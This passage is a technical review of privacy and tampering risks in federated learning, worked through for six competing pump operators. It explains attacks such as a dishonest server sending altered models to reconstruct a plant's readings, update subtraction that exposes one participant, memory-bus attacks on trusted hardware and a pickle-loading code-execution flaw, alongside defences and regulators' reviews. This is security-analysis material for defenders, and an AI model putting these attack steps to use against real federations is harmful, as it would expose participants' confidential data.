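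In the measurements by Liao and colleagues, traffic grows by six bytes per parameter, apparently three for the masked update and three for the returned sum. An unprotected exchange of 32-bit numbers takes eight bytes, more than the masked version, because masking participants round their values to 16 bits. On three image tasks with 100 participants, accuracy fell from 92.0% to 91.8%, from 79.0% to 78.2% and from 99.1% to 97.4%, and training took 7% to 11% more rounds. Liao and colleagues attribute this to the rounding, although the 1.7-point loss seems large for numbers with 65,536 possible values.

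### One message per round for small devices

Double masking takes several exchanges per round, which is a burden for a sensor on a weak radio link. The protocol by Emmaka and Tran needs only one message from each participant after the initial key exchange. They ran all the participants and the server on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer. With 50 participants and 8,192 values, a participant needed 0.43 seconds per round and the server needed 0.19 seconds.

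Each participant uploaded 787 kilobytes, about 12 times the size of the raw values at eight bytes each, or 24 times at the four bytes models normally use. Because the encryption works in blocks of fixed size, a pump model with 10,000 parameters would need the next larger block and about 1.6 megabytes, compared with 40 kilobytes unprotected. On the slow link of 0.1 megabits per second that Castiglione and colleagues considered, the upload would take two minutes instead of three seconds.

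The tests included no dropouts. Emmaka and Tran suggest handling them with secret sharing, at the cost of further messages.

The published protocol derives the masks from secrets that the participants agree on once, at the start, and its description includes no round number. If the masks repeat, the server can compare a plant's updates between rounds. Suppose that plant A's mask is 89 and its updates in two rounds are 4 and 5. By adding the two parts of A's message, the server gets about 93 and then 94, which shows that the update rose by 1. Implementers can prevent this by mixing the round number into the mask generator.

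Emmaka and Tran chose their encryption parameters to withstand quantum computers, but the masks come from elliptic-curve key agreement, which may not withstand them.

### The cost of homomorphic encryption

Herath, Rahulamathavan and colleagues (2025), in *DSFL*, compared three kinds of aggregation with ten participants. Their own system splits each update between two servers.

| Method | Time per round | Message size |
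|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 22.4 ms | 512 KB |
| Homomorphic encryption | 1,020.3 ms | 13.2 MB |
| DSFL, two servers | 55.9 ms | 1,088 KB |

Homomorphic encryption took about 46 times as long as plain averaging and produced 26 times the traffic, close to the factor of 24 for the one-message protocol. The measured message was only 512 kilobytes, or about 130,000 parameters at four bytes each, whereas the ResNet-18 network that Herath and colleagues trained in their accuracy tests takes about 45 megabytes. At the same ratio, an encrypted update of that network would be more than a gigabyte.

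For the pump model, homomorphic encryption adds little noticeable overhead at a plant with a wired connection. For an image-inspection network that trains over hundreds of rounds, masking adds far less overhead than homomorphic encryption.

### Noise in small groups

Differential privacy for whole participants is harder to achieve in smaller groups, as an early experiment shows. In *Differentially Private Federated Learning*, Geyer, Klein and Nabi (2017) trained a digit-recognition model with noise that hid each participant's contribution, at $\varepsilon = 8$. They stopped each run when it had used up its privacy budget.

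| Participants | Rounds before the allowance ran out | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 54 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 412 | 96% |

Without noise, the model reached 97% accuracy. With 100 participants, noise at $\varepsilon = 8$ lowered this by 19 percentage points and still gave only a weak guarantee. An attacker who starts out undecided whether a participant took part could become up to 99.97% certain, compared with 62% at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. Six plants would do worse, which leaves them with noise that protects single records rather than whole participants.

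### A server that sends out different models

The security proof for masking guarantees that the server learns only the sum of the participants' updates. It does not cover the model on which the participants computed those updates, and a dishonest server chooses that model. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2022) describes an attack that exploits this gap.

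The server sends the ordinary model to its target, plant A, and an altered model to the other five plants. In the altered model, the neurons have biases so negative that no pump reading can activate them, so their gradients are zero. If plant A computes the gradients 14.4, 0.62 and 0.2 from the earlier example, the masks cancel and the sum is also 14.4, 0.62 and 0.2. The server divides the first two numbers by the third and obtains plant A's readings, 72 °C and 3.1 mm/s. The attack does not violate the protocol's proven guarantee that the server learns nothing but the sum.

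*LOKI* (Zhao, Sharma et al., 2023) extended the idea to all participants at once. The server gives each participant a differently altered network, so that their contributions end up in separate parts of the sum. With 100 participants, the attack recovered between 76% and 86% of all training images in one round and linked each recovered image to the participant it came from.

The plants can defeat both attacks by checking that they all received the same model. Each plant computes a hash of the model, signs it and sends it to the others, which adds a few kilobytes per plant. Pasquini and colleagues proposed the even simpler method of feeding the hash into the generator that produces the masks. If two plants hold different models, their shared masks no longer cancel, and the server gets only random numbers.

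Comparing the models that participants receive doesn't help if the server sends the same altered model to everyone. In experiments by Diana and colleagues, a dishonest server used a specially built network to separate 2,048 census records from a single participant. If six plants each send one gradient, the sum acts like the gradient of one larger batch, so the same network should separate 2,048 records spread across the plants.

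A stronger remedy is for the plants to use their own copy of the model instead of relying on the server's. In the protocol by Liao and colleagues, the plants compute the new model from the masked total and check the result, so they can start the next round from that copy. They would still have to agree on the first model, for example by generating it from a random seed that all six know.

Under plain averaging, one malicious plant can set the shared model to anything it likes, including a network built to separate records. Because that plant also receives the next round's average, it could in principle read the other plants' records without the server's help. Preventing this requires checking the updates, which masking hides.

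### Four ways to check hidden updates

Researchers have tried to keep the updates secret while still controlling what goes into the model, or at least what comes out of the server. Each approach still requires trust in some other party or component.

| Approach | What the plants have to trust | Attacker who remains |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that a hidden update is within bounds | The cryptography and the other plants' keys | A plant whose harmful update stays within the bounds |
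| Two servers that each hold half of every update | That the two servers never cooperate | Both servers together and, in some designs, one server alone |
| Trusted hardware | The manufacturer, the program and whoever has access to the machine | Someone who can open the machine |
| Check on the server's total, with the model hidden | That no plant helps the server | A plant that sends a false update |

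### Proofs that an update is within bounds

*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2023) adds zero-knowledge proofs to masking. Each participant publishes a *commitment* to its update, a value that fixes the update without revealing it. The participant then proves that the committed numbers are within a limit, either on each parameter or on the length of the whole update. The server sums only the updates with valid proofs.

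In 2017 Bonawitz and colleagues judged such proofs too resource-intensive. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2022) reduced their extra traffic to about a tenth of the traffic that masking alone requires. A participant needed less than 80 seconds of computation for 250,000 values of 16 bits. If the time grows in proportion to the number of values, the pump model with 10,000 parameters would take about three seconds per round and a ResNet-18 network about an hour. *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) allowed more general checks, which the participants carry out on secret shares of one another's updates. With 100 participants, a tenth of them malicious, it trained a digit-recognition model to the same accuracy as an undisturbed one, taking 2.4 seconds per round.

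A limit on update length works best against attackers who must multiply their updates by a large factor, such as a small plant attempting model replacement. Plant A, with its factor of 2.5, might stay below the limit, especially if the limit allows for legitimate differences between plants. A limit of 0.10 on the vibration parameter would stop A's sabotage early but would also reject plant F's legitimate change of +0.40.

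### Two servers that do not cooperate

With two servers, plants don't have to prove anything about their updates. Each plant splits its update into two random-looking parts and sends one to each server. The servers can then compare updates by exchanging partial results. For the six firms, the software company might run one server and a trade association the other. Running both servers in the same company's data centre would give no protection.

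In *DP2Guard*, Han, Li and colleagues (2025) designed a protected aggregation system for industrial devices.

| Plant | Update | Part sent to server 1 | Part sent to server 2 | Server 1's part minus its mean of 24 | Server 2's part minus its mean of −20 | Sum of the two differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 64 | −60 | 40 | −40 | 0 |
| B | 7 | −23 | 30 | −47 | 50 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 31 | −30 | 7 | −10 | −3 |

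Server 1 sends its differences to server 2, which adds its own. The last column shows how far each update lies from the average of all updates. Server 2 uses these deviations to calculate two scores for each participant. One measures how far the deviation extends in the direction in which the updates differ most, and the other measures how closely its direction matches those of the other deviations. A clustering method then sorts the participants into two groups. If the groups are clearly separate, the server treats the smaller one as malicious. It also keeps a trust score for each participant, which depends partly on past rounds and sets the participant's weight in the average.

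Han and colleagues tested this with 50 participants on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and small photographs, but not on industrial data. The table gives the accuracy on the photographs when the participants' data differed from one another and ten of the 50 participants were malicious, roughly equivalent to one plant in six.

| Rule | False labels | Attack by Fang and colleagues | MinMax attack |
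|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 54.4% | 35.4% | 53.4% |
| Multi-Krum (averages several updates chosen by Krum) | 62.0% | 50.8% | 58.0% |
| FLTrust | 65.8% | 64.5% | 64.5% |
| DP2Guard | 68.0% | 66.5% | 67.5% |

DP2Guard did slightly better than FLTrust without needing a clean data set on the server. In a federation of six, however, the smaller group might well be plant F alone. It is also unclear what happens to suspects, because according to the text they are excluded from the average, but the published formula sums over all participants, weighted by trust score. With the recommended setting, 70% of a participant's score carries over from the previous round, so a plant with a good record could attack once and lose less than a third of its score.

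The more serious problem is privacy, because server 2 can read every participant's update while following the protocol. Han and colleagues state a theorem that neither server alone learns anything about an update. But server 2 knows the deviations 0, 3 and −3, and the system publishes the average, here 4, on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party can rewrite. Adding the average to the deviations gives the exact updates, 4, 7 and 1. Unequal weights do not prevent this because the system publishes those too. The reconstruction tests, in which an attacker obtained only noise, evidently did not combine the deviations with the average.

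Herath and colleagues found a related flaw in LSFL, an older two-server scheme. For every participant, one server receives half of the other server's part minus the average. If a single participant tells that server the part it sent to the other one, the server can calculate the average and then everyone else's parts. Combining these with the parts it already holds gives it the updates, so in a group of six plants, one disloyal plant is enough to expose the other five.

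DSFL, the proposed replacement, compares groups of participants instead of individuals. In the paper's example, ten participants form seven groups, six with three members and one with all ten. The servers measure how far each group's average lies from the overall average. Each participant's score is the sum of its groups' distances, and the servers keep the participants whose scores are closest to the median. Seven group sums are too few to determine ten unknown updates, so neither server can solve for them.

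The argument holds only if no plant colludes with the server, and it doesn't account for what the final step reveals. If two members of a group of three give the server their updates, it can subtract them from the group sum to get the third. Leaving out a single suspect is worse, because the server then needs no help. Suppose five plants have updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0 and 1.0 and plant F has 1.6. The server calculates the average of all six, 1.1, and after the check it calculates the average without F, 1.0. It can then calculate 6 × 1.1 − 5 × 1.0 = 1.6, which is the update of F, the most unusual plant.

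In tests of DSFL, a fifth of the participants flipped labels and reversed their updates. On photographs in ten categories, with participants holding different data, DSFL reached 95.05% accuracy, compared with 55.16% for plain averaging. The paper reports 94.71% for homomorphic encryption in the same comparison. Homomorphic encryption hides the updates but still includes malicious ones in the average, so it should have done about as badly as plain averaging. Either the encrypted baseline included a filter that the paper doesn't describe or the figures are unreliable.

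A more careful way to use two servers is *secure two-party computation*, in which they run the whole comparison on hidden numbers and learn only its outcome. This is slow because the servers must exchange messages to multiply two hidden numbers, and each distance between two updates needs one multiplication per parameter. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning*, measured 14,840 seconds, about four hours, for one round of an existing robust rule with 32 participants and a ResNet-18 network.

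The two servers reduce this by shrinking the updates first. They draw the same random list of plus and minus signs, and each server applies the signs to its part of an update and adds up the results. An update of (3, 5, −2, 4) with the signs +, −, −, + becomes 3 − 5 + 2 + 4 = 4. Each server can do this on its own part because additions need no messages. Repeating it with other signs turns each update into a short list of numbers. With eight participants, the list has 1,465 numbers instead of 11 million. Apart from a constant factor, the squared distances between these lists differ from the true ones by at most about 10%, with high probability. The servers compare the short lists but average the full updates.

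| ResNet-18 with Multi-Krum | Time, original method | Time, shortened updates | Traffic between servers, original | Traffic between servers, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 participants | 188 s | 10 s | 196 GB | 0.17 GB |
| 8 participants | 931 s | 25 s | 911 GB | 0.27 GB |

For six plants, this makes it practical to run a robust rule on hidden updates, even for a large network. Zhang and colleagues report nearly the same resistance to attacks as with full-length updates. The servers reveal only the average of the accepted updates, not of all updates, so the subtraction that exposes F in DSFL fails here. The method assumes that both servers follow the protocol, and a dishonest one could change its part of the result. It also has the weaknesses of the rule it runs, so it accepts a malicious plant whose updates stay close to the honest ones.

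### Trusted hardware and the attacks of 2025

Wu and colleagues measured how much harm an operator can do by choosing which messages reach the code in a protected processor. In one test, the operator of a single protected server let through only 20 updates per round instead of 50. In another, the operator left out the participants that held pictures of trucks. With DIST-FL, their system of several protected servers, the operator of one server could not do either of these things.

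| Test | Single protected server | DIST-FL |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, fewer updates | 72% | 86.6% |
| Photographs, trucks left out (accuracy on trucks) | 12.5% | 84.0% |
| Second image data set, fewer updates | 74.0% | 82.4% |
| Second image data set, one kind of data left out (accuracy on that kind) | 15.2% | 81.6% |

The exact values are somewhat uncertain because the paper reports the same accuracies, 86.6% and 82.4%, in the attack tests, which ran for 30 rounds, and for undisturbed training over 1,000 and 500 rounds. The drop on the excluded data is too large for this uncertainty to matter.

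DIST-FL prevents such exclusions with $2f+1$ servers, of which up to $f$ may be dishonest. In each round, a leader sends the other servers a list of the updates it has received, and they forward any that are missing. The leader may start averaging only after $f+1$ servers have confirmed, at least one of which must be honest. Training took 2,350 seconds to reach 84% accuracy, compared with 1,210 seconds on a single protected server. A purely cryptographic computation among three parties reached only 39% after 2,097 seconds.

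Six plants may not need several servers. If the program averages only when it has all six updates, each tied to the current round, the operator cannot leave out a plant, and repeating the round gives the same result. However, a round is lost whenever a plant is offline.

Wu and colleagues assume that nobody can read the protected memory. In 2025, three groups of experiments undermined that assumption for cases where an attacker can open the machine. In each, a small circuit board sat between the processor and its memory modules. The processor encrypts what it writes to memory, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value, so an observer can tell when a value at an address repeats.

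De Meulemeester, Oswald and colleagues (2025), in *Battering RAM*, built a circuit board for about 50 dollars and used it to read data protected by Intel's SGX. In *WireTap* (2025), researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University extracted the key that an SGX processor uses to sign its attestations. *TEE.fail* (2025) extended these attacks to newer memory and to the current protection features of Intel and AMD, using equipment that cost less than 1,000 dollars. Both manufacturers consider physical attacks outside the scope of these features.

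A stolen attestation key is worse than a single leak because its holder can run any program on an unprotected computer and sign a statement that it is the program the six firms agreed on. The plants would find the statement valid and send their updates, which the holder could then read.

Using several servers helps against a dishonest operator but gives a physical attacker more targets. In DIST-FL every server derives the key that decrypts the updates, so with three servers an attacker needs to compromise only one of them. The six firms should therefore ask who can physically reach the servers. If the software company rents a protected machine from a large cloud provider, its own staff cannot attach a circuit board to it, but the plants have to trust the provider's technicians instead.

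### Checking the server's total and hiding the model

In EIFL, the protocol by Liao and colleagues, the participants check the server's total and hide the finished model from the server, but the updates themselves go unchecked. With 20 participants and 100,000 parameters, these protections take 0.13 of the 2.1 seconds per round. The data for the check comes to about 1.6 kilobytes per participant and does not grow with the model. An earlier scheme with the same aims needed 27 seconds just to hide the model from the server, whereas EIFL needs less than a millisecond.

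If a participant drops out after sending its masked update but before the check, the server has to send that whole update to all the others so that they can subtract it. With six plants and a small model, this extra traffic is negligible.

The published formulas have a gap similar to the one in the one-message protocol, because they mask the check result with the same random streams as the update. If an implementation takes the same first number from each stream both times, the server can subtract one message from the other and obtain one equation about the plant's update in every round. One equation for 100,000 unknowns reveals little, but using a separate part of the stream would avoid the leak without adding overhead. EIFL also uses the P-256 curve for key agreement, so it needs the same replacement as the older masking protocols.

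A plant that cooperates with the server can defeat both protections by passing on its copy of the model and helping to disguise a false total. In the earlier example, the false total (13, 4) failed because the check required 59 and the plants' reports added up to 54. If plant B reports 36 instead of 31, the reports add up to 59 and the false total passes.

B can spoil the model without the server's help, because EIFL accepts any update. The server also cannot test the model for sudden losses of accuracy or for backdoors, because the model is hidden from it. Each plant has to run these tests on its own records before the model reaches its pumps.

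## What platforms, disclosed flaws and regulators' reviews show

A protection tested in the laboratory helps a factory only if the factory's software includes it and someone turns it on. Evidence about practice is more limited than evidence from experiments, and consists of platform documentation, operators' own papers, vulnerability databases, regulators' reviews and a few surveys.

### What the platforms list

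Chen and colleagues' table lists the protections of 14 federated-learning platforms, nine from industry and five from academia. Some platforms only simulate a federation, while others also connect real organisations. In the table, multi-party computation means several computers calculate jointly on numbers that none of them can read alone.

| Platform | Purpose | Secure aggregation | Homomorphic encryption | Multi-party computation | Differential privacy | Trusted hardware | Robust rule |
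|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Industry** | | | | | | | |
| TFF (Google) | Simulation | – | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| FLUTE (Microsoft) | Simulation | – | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| FATE (WeBank) | Deployment | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| IBM FL | Deployment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Krum |
| MindSpore Federated (Huawei) | Deployment | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| PySyft (OpenMined) | Deployment | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
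| FedLearner (ByteDance) | Deployment | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| FederatedScope (Alibaba) | Both | – | Yes | – | Yes | – | Krum, Bulyan and others |
| PaddleFL (Baidu) | Both | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| **Academia** | | | | | | | |
| FedScale | Simulation | Yes | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| FedML | Both | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| FedLab | Simulation | – | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| PFLlib | Simulation | – | – | – | Yes | – | – |
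| Flower | Simulation | Yes | – | – | Yes | – | Krum, Bulyan |

The table lists secure aggregation for four of the nine industry platforms and a robust aggregation rule for three of all 14 platforms. Differential privacy is the most common protection, listed for 12 platforms, and trusted hardware is the least common, listed for one. All nine industry platforms offer FedAvg, and it is the only aggregation algorithm listed for five of them.

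The lack of robust aggregation rules matters more to the six pump operators than the lack of secure aggregation. Without secure aggregation, the server can read every update and could look for a saboteur, but most of these platforms include no rule for doing so. Chen and colleagues leave multiplied updates out of their backdoor tests partly because a server without secure aggregation could detect them, but this is true only where someone has added a check.

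IBM FL and Flower both list secure aggregation and Krum, but an operator may not be able to use them together, because masking hides the updates that Krum compares.

The table also undercounts security features. Google's TFF has included an aggregator that clips large updates and replaces extreme ones with zeros, as well as an interface for secure aggregation. If these count, five of the nine industry platforms offer secure aggregation and four of the 14 offer some defence against extreme updates. Flower's version 1 releases can connect separate organisations' computers, so it is more than a simulator. A table like this is useful for seeing which features developers advertise, but it is a poor guide to what an installed system does.

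### Available and switched on

NVIDIA FLARE, an open-source platform that Chen and colleagues leave out, illustrates the difference. In its version 2 releases, whoever sets up the federation runs a provisioning step that issues certificates to the server and each participant, which then connect by mutual TLS. Any further protection depends on how the training job is configured. Homomorphic encryption and added noise are *filters*, small programs that process an update before it leaves the plant or after it reaches the server, and the operator has to add them. Without filters, the server in a standard averaging job can read all six updates.

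When the encryption filter is on, the server receives a public key and every participant receives the same secret key, so any one plant that colludes with the server can give it the key to decrypt everyone's updates. An operator who only confirms that the platform supports homomorphic encryption would miss this weakness, which shows up only in how the platform distributes its keys.

Flower works similarly. The user chooses an aggregation strategy, usually FedAvg, and can replace it with the median, a trimmed mean or Krum by changing a few lines of code. Secure aggregation needs an extra component on the server and a matching one at each participant. If the six firms hire a software company to run the server, they should ask for the job configuration as well as the name of the platform, because the configuration determines who can read what.

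### Protections in running federations

Operators' own papers come closer to practice. They describe what a system did, although no operator has much reason to publish its weak points.

Google's keyboard is the best-documented large federation. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes a system in which phones take part anonymously, but Android's attestation service helps ensure that only genuine phones and apps join, which gives some protection against false updates. When a training task uses secure aggregation, the server divides the phones into groups of at least a set size. The work of masking updates grows with the square of the group size, which limits each group to some hundreds of phones.

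*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2023) reports on more than twenty language models that Google trained and deployed in its Gboard keyboard. All had formal differential-privacy guarantees, and Google committed to such guarantees for all later neural language models in Gboard. Only two of the deployed models also used secure aggregation. For the others, users had to trust Google to handle the updates from their phones properly.

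The guarantees use a measure called $\rho$, which lay between 0.2 and 2. A standard formula converts it to the $\varepsilon$ of the usual definition:

$$\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}$$

With $\delta$ of one in ten billion, $\varepsilon$ ranges from about 4.5 to 15.6. At 4.5, an attacker who starts out 50% certain that a phone took part could in the worst case become 98.9% certain. At 15.6, the limit on the attacker's certainty is practically meaningless. Real attackers probably learn far less than the worst case allows.

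The closest documented parallel to the pump operators is MELLODDY, a European project in which ten competing pharmaceutical companies trained models to predict how molecules behave in laboratory tests. Heyndrickx and colleagues report in *MELLODDY* (2023) that the combined data included more than 2.6 billion measurements on over 21 million molecules, and that all ten companies improved their own models. The companies shared only the lower layers of the network and kept their output layers private. The output layers would have revealed which biological targets each company was testing.

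Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues describe the platform in *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022). It ran in Amazon's cloud, where each company had its own account, and it combined the companies' gradients cryptographically after every training iteration. This hid each company's gradient from the server. But reconstructing training data works best from the gradient of a single iteration, and every company received the combined result. A company could subtract its own contribution to get the average of the other nine.

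The consortium looked into such leaks. An audit covered the platform's privacy and security, and Pejó, Remeli and colleagues adapted known inference attacks to the project's setting and tested several protections in *Collaborative Drug Discovery* (2022). This is more than most federations have published. An audit shows that competent people looked for weaknesses before the system ran, but it cannot rule out that a participant exploited one afterwards.

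Most published results in banking come from trials. Swift, the network through which banks exchange payment messages, reported in 2025 that 13 banks had tested a jointly trained fraud model, which found twice as many known frauds as a model trained at one bank. The trial used ten million artificial transactions, so it put no customer data at risk and gave fraudsters no reason to interfere.

In manufacturing, the published description of the Siemens system does not quantify the privacy its added noise provides. No comparable description exists for a federation of competing manufacturers.

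A German and an Italian hospital have used a different design, according to *En stärkt förmåga till modern datadelning* ("a stronger capacity for modern data sharing"), a report by a Swedish government inquiry into privacy technology (Utredningen om integritetsfrämjande teknik i förvaltningen, 2026). Each hospital encrypted its data on patients with adrenal metastases, and three servers calculated joint statistics, each handling only part of the information. The researchers found that installing and running the system required expertise, and that ethical approvals and contracts took a lot of work because the method was new. The project computed averages and similar statistics and did not train a network, so it gives little indication of how demanding the method would be for a large model.

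### Flaws in the software

A federation that specifies the right protections can still run vulnerable software. The US National Vulnerability Database, which catalogues publicly disclosed flaws, lists several in federated-learning platforms.

One of the earliest disclosed flaws, CVE-2020-25459, affected WeBank's FATE up to version 1.4.2. It was in a function that synchronises a decision tree between two organisations holding different facts about the same customers, such as a bank and an online shop, and it let an attacker read sensitive information during joint training. FATE has one of the longest lists of cryptographic protections in the table, but the flaw was in the ordinary code around them.

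NVIDIA disclosed a more dangerous kind of flaw in FLARE in 2022. Versions before 2.1.4 used pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects, to load data that arrived over the network (CVE-2022-34668). A pickle file can name a function and the values to pass to it, and the loading program calls that function while rebuilding the object. An attacker could therefore send the server a file that looked like an update but ran the attacker's code when the server loaded it. According to the advisory, the attacker needed network access but no special privileges. Two related flaws, in how the software handled its certificates and its configuration files, affected versions before 2.1.2 (CVE-2022-31604 and CVE-2022-31605).

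An attacker who can run programs on the server can read every unmasked update, replace the shared model and send each plant a different version, all without the methods in the earlier sections. The same weakness is worse on a plant's computer. If that computer loads the shared model in an unsafe format, whoever controls the server can run programs inside the plant's network and copy the pump records directly, without having to reconstruct them.

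Signatures help only if the receiver checks them on the raw file before loading it. They also don't stop a legitimate participant from sending a file containing instructions. A better remedy is a format that can hold only numbers and a short list of permitted object types. NVIDIA has since added a serialiser to FLARE that rebuilds only registered types.

Similar flaws occur in the libraries these platforms use. Many federations train their networks with PyTorch, which has an option to load only a model's weights that was meant to be safe. In 2025 its developers disclosed that a crafted file could still run code when loaded this way (CVE-2025-32434). Version 2.6 fixed the flaw. A plant would remain exposed if it kept an older version because a control-system supplier had certified that version.

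Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023) that real attackers of machine-learning systems tend to prefer simple methods to the optimisation that researchers study. Exploiting unsafe loading is one such method, and it requires no knowledge of the model, the aggregation rule or the other plants' data.

Vulnerability records show that a particular version had a particular flaw. They are little help in judging which platform is safest, because a platform with many users and a security team collects more entries than one that nobody has examined. FedLab or PFLlib may have no entries only because they are research tools.

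### No confirmed attack, and what that is worth

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker tampering with a working federation or reconstructing data from one, but this absence is weak evidence of safety. Chen and colleagues simulate their attacks, and the regulators describe attacks that could happen.

Few federations are running, and the attacks would be hard to notice. A curious server reconstructs records on its own computers, from messages it was supposed to receive, and leaves no trace at the plants. A participant who sends false updates looks much like an honest one with unusual machines, and nobody can inspect all the plants' records to tell them apart.

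Victims also have little reason to disclose attacks. European data-protection law requires organisations to report certain breaches of personal data, but vibration readings and recipes are usually not personal data, so a firm that loses them may not have to report the loss under that law. Competitors who find that one of them has sabotaged a shared model may prefer to settle the matter under their contract.

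A simple calculation shows how little the silence rules out. Suppose that federations have run for a total of $N$ years, that attacks occur independently at a rate of $r$ per federation per year, and that a fraction $d$ of them becomes publicly known. The chance that no attack becomes known is $e^{-Ndr}$. This falls below 5% only if $r$ is greater than about

$$\frac{3}{Nd}$$

With 50 federations running for two years each, $N$ is 100 federation-years. If every attack became known, the absence of reported attacks would imply a rate of at most about 0.03 attacks per federation per year, or one every 33 years. If one attack in ten became known, the limit would be 0.3 a year, and if one in a hundred did, it would be three a year. The values of $N$ and $d$ are guesses, but no better ones are available.

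### Two Swedish hospitals

Regulators have examined a few federations in detail, mostly because of personal data. The most consequential review concerned two Swedish healthcare providers, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital. Supported by AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, they wanted to train a model that predicts whether a heart-failure patient will return to hospital within 30 days. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection, IMY, advised them in workshops in autumn 2022 and published its conclusions in *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* (2023).

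In its review, IMY found that each hospital appeared to have a legal basis for training on its own patients' data. It also concluded that exchanging weights could disclose one hospital's patient data to the other. Such a disclosure needs its own legal basis, and Swedish law generally keeps patient data secret. IMY did not examine whether an exception to secrecy applied, so it did not forbid the project.

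The second conclusion rests on two attacks that need only the finished shared model and the attacker's own records. In the first, membership inference, one of the two hospitals runs the shared model on its own patients, whose records were used in training, and on invented patients. It then trains a second model to predict from the outputs which group a patient belongs to. Suppose the shared model gives a readmission probability of about 0.97 for readmitted patients in its training data and about 0.80 for similar invented ones. If a 67-year-old woman with a three-day stay scores 0.96 and is not among the attacking hospital's own patients, the attacker infers that the other hospital treated her. The attack requires the two hospitals' patients to be reasonably alike, and it works better the more closely the model has fitted its training records.

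In the second attack, model inversion, the hospital starts with a random patient and changes the values step by step until the model predicts readmission with near certainty. IMY describes a score close to 1 as a sign that the patient was probably in the training data. That inference is doubtful, because the search finds a typical readmission according to the model, which may not match any real person. A model that has learned that age and long stays raise the risk may give 0.99 to a 105-year-old with a 60-day stay, whether or not such a patient existed.

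The hospitals estimated that an attack would take specialist knowledge, intent and a couple of weeks' work, and might then succeed. Nobody tested this, and the project used no real patient data. The review therefore shows how a regulator reasons about the risk but does not measure it.

The same conclusion could have been reached more directly. IMY was concerned that the local weights might "remember" patients, and in a federation of two, each hospital can obtain the other's local weights by subtracting its own contribution from the aggregate.

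Valadi and colleagues, one of whom works at AI Sweden, report that the project was not extended after the review. They present the case as an example of regulators' concern about reconstructing records from individual updates, but the two attacks that IMY describes use the trained model instead. Their experiments found reconstruction from updates unlikely for modern image networks, which does not resolve the question the hospitals faced. They also acknowledge that their findings may not apply to a model trained on tabular data.

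### A softer line, with the same caveats

IMY limited its conclusion to the case before it. It named several risk-reduction measures that the pilot had not explored, including simpler models, less training and differential privacy. The inquiry likewise said in 2026 that the pilot had tested no other privacy technology alongside federated learning, and that adding one might have changed the result.

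In response to IMY's review, *Can the use of privacy enhancing technologies enable federated learning* addressed part of the question in 2023. It tested standard textbook models with differential privacy and with fully homomorphic encryption, and found the encryption promising. However, encryption does not prevent the two attacks IMY described if both hospitals can decrypt and query the shared model.

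In its report on 2020 to 2024, IMY asked for more emphasis on privacy-friendly technology and for clear guidance to reduce legal uncertainty. In March 2026, the Swedish government reported to parliament that IMY had recommended more state funding for research in this area. Valadi and colleagues call this a shift in regulatory posture, though the emphasis has changed more than the law. The inquiry found that the technologies count as safeguards but do not create a right to share data, so organisations still need a legal basis for whatever the exchange discloses. It proposed no new legal requirements, but recommended that the Agency for Digital Government advise public bodies and that the Tax Agency build a shared service for multi-party computation.

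### Norwegian banks

The Norwegian Data Protection Authority took a milder view of a similar attack in *Finterai*, its report from a 2022 project on a start-up that wanted banks to train models for detecting money laundering together. Each bank sees too few criminal transactions to learn what distinguishes them, so its system flags many innocent ones, which employees have to check by hand.

The authority judged the risk of someone reconstructing personal data from the trained models to be low but difficult to evaluate. It also concluded that the banks would be legally responsible for the processing, and that Finterai would probably act on their behalf. Finterai's tasks would include monitoring the models for weaknesses and making sure they contained no personal data. The system's supplier would therefore do the technical check, and the authority's difficulty in evaluating the risk suggests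 that this check would be hard to carry out.

The Swedish and Norwegian conclusions differ less than they seem to. The Swedish authority, IMY, asked whether it could rule out a disclosure and concluded that it could not. The Norwegian authority assessed how likely a disclosure was. Neither tested this by attacking a trained model. One regulator may therefore tell a federation's lawyers that disclosure is possible, and the other that it is unlikely, based on the same published attacks.

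Both reviews also looked at plans. IMY chose an early-stage project that had not begun processing the data and agreed to a public report. *From watchdogs to partners in tech innovation* (Paul and Åm, 2025) studied the Norwegian scheme through exit reports and other documents. The scheme takes about four projects a year, and its advice is not binding. Organisations that volunteer for such scrutiny are probably more careful than average, and none of the reviews can show how a federation behaves after years of operation.

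### General guidance

The fullest European guidance is a joint paper by Spain's data-protection agency (AEPD) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. AEPD and EDPS (2025) warn against assuming that the exchanged updates or the resulting model are anonymous. They argue that an organisation using federated learning has to check for personal data not only in the final model, as in ordinary machine learning, but also in the local models it sends out, which are more likely to reveal such data because they have just been trained on one participant's data.

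They also cover tampering, and distinguish false training data from updates that an attacker alters on a participant's device or in transit. For confidentiality, they list secure aggregation, trusted hardware, differential privacy and encryption of stored data, together with ordinary security measures, because no single technology is enough.

Some of this advice conflicts in practice. To counter false data, the paper suggests that the server look for statistical outliers among the updates, but secure aggregation prevents the server from seeing individual updates. To judge data quality, it suggests that the server ask for statistics about each participant's records and use them to set that participant's weight. The pump operators would then disclose operating figures to protect the model, and a dishonest plant could invent them. The paper states that it does not represent a policy position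 of the Supervisor, so a firm cannot rely on it as a ruling.

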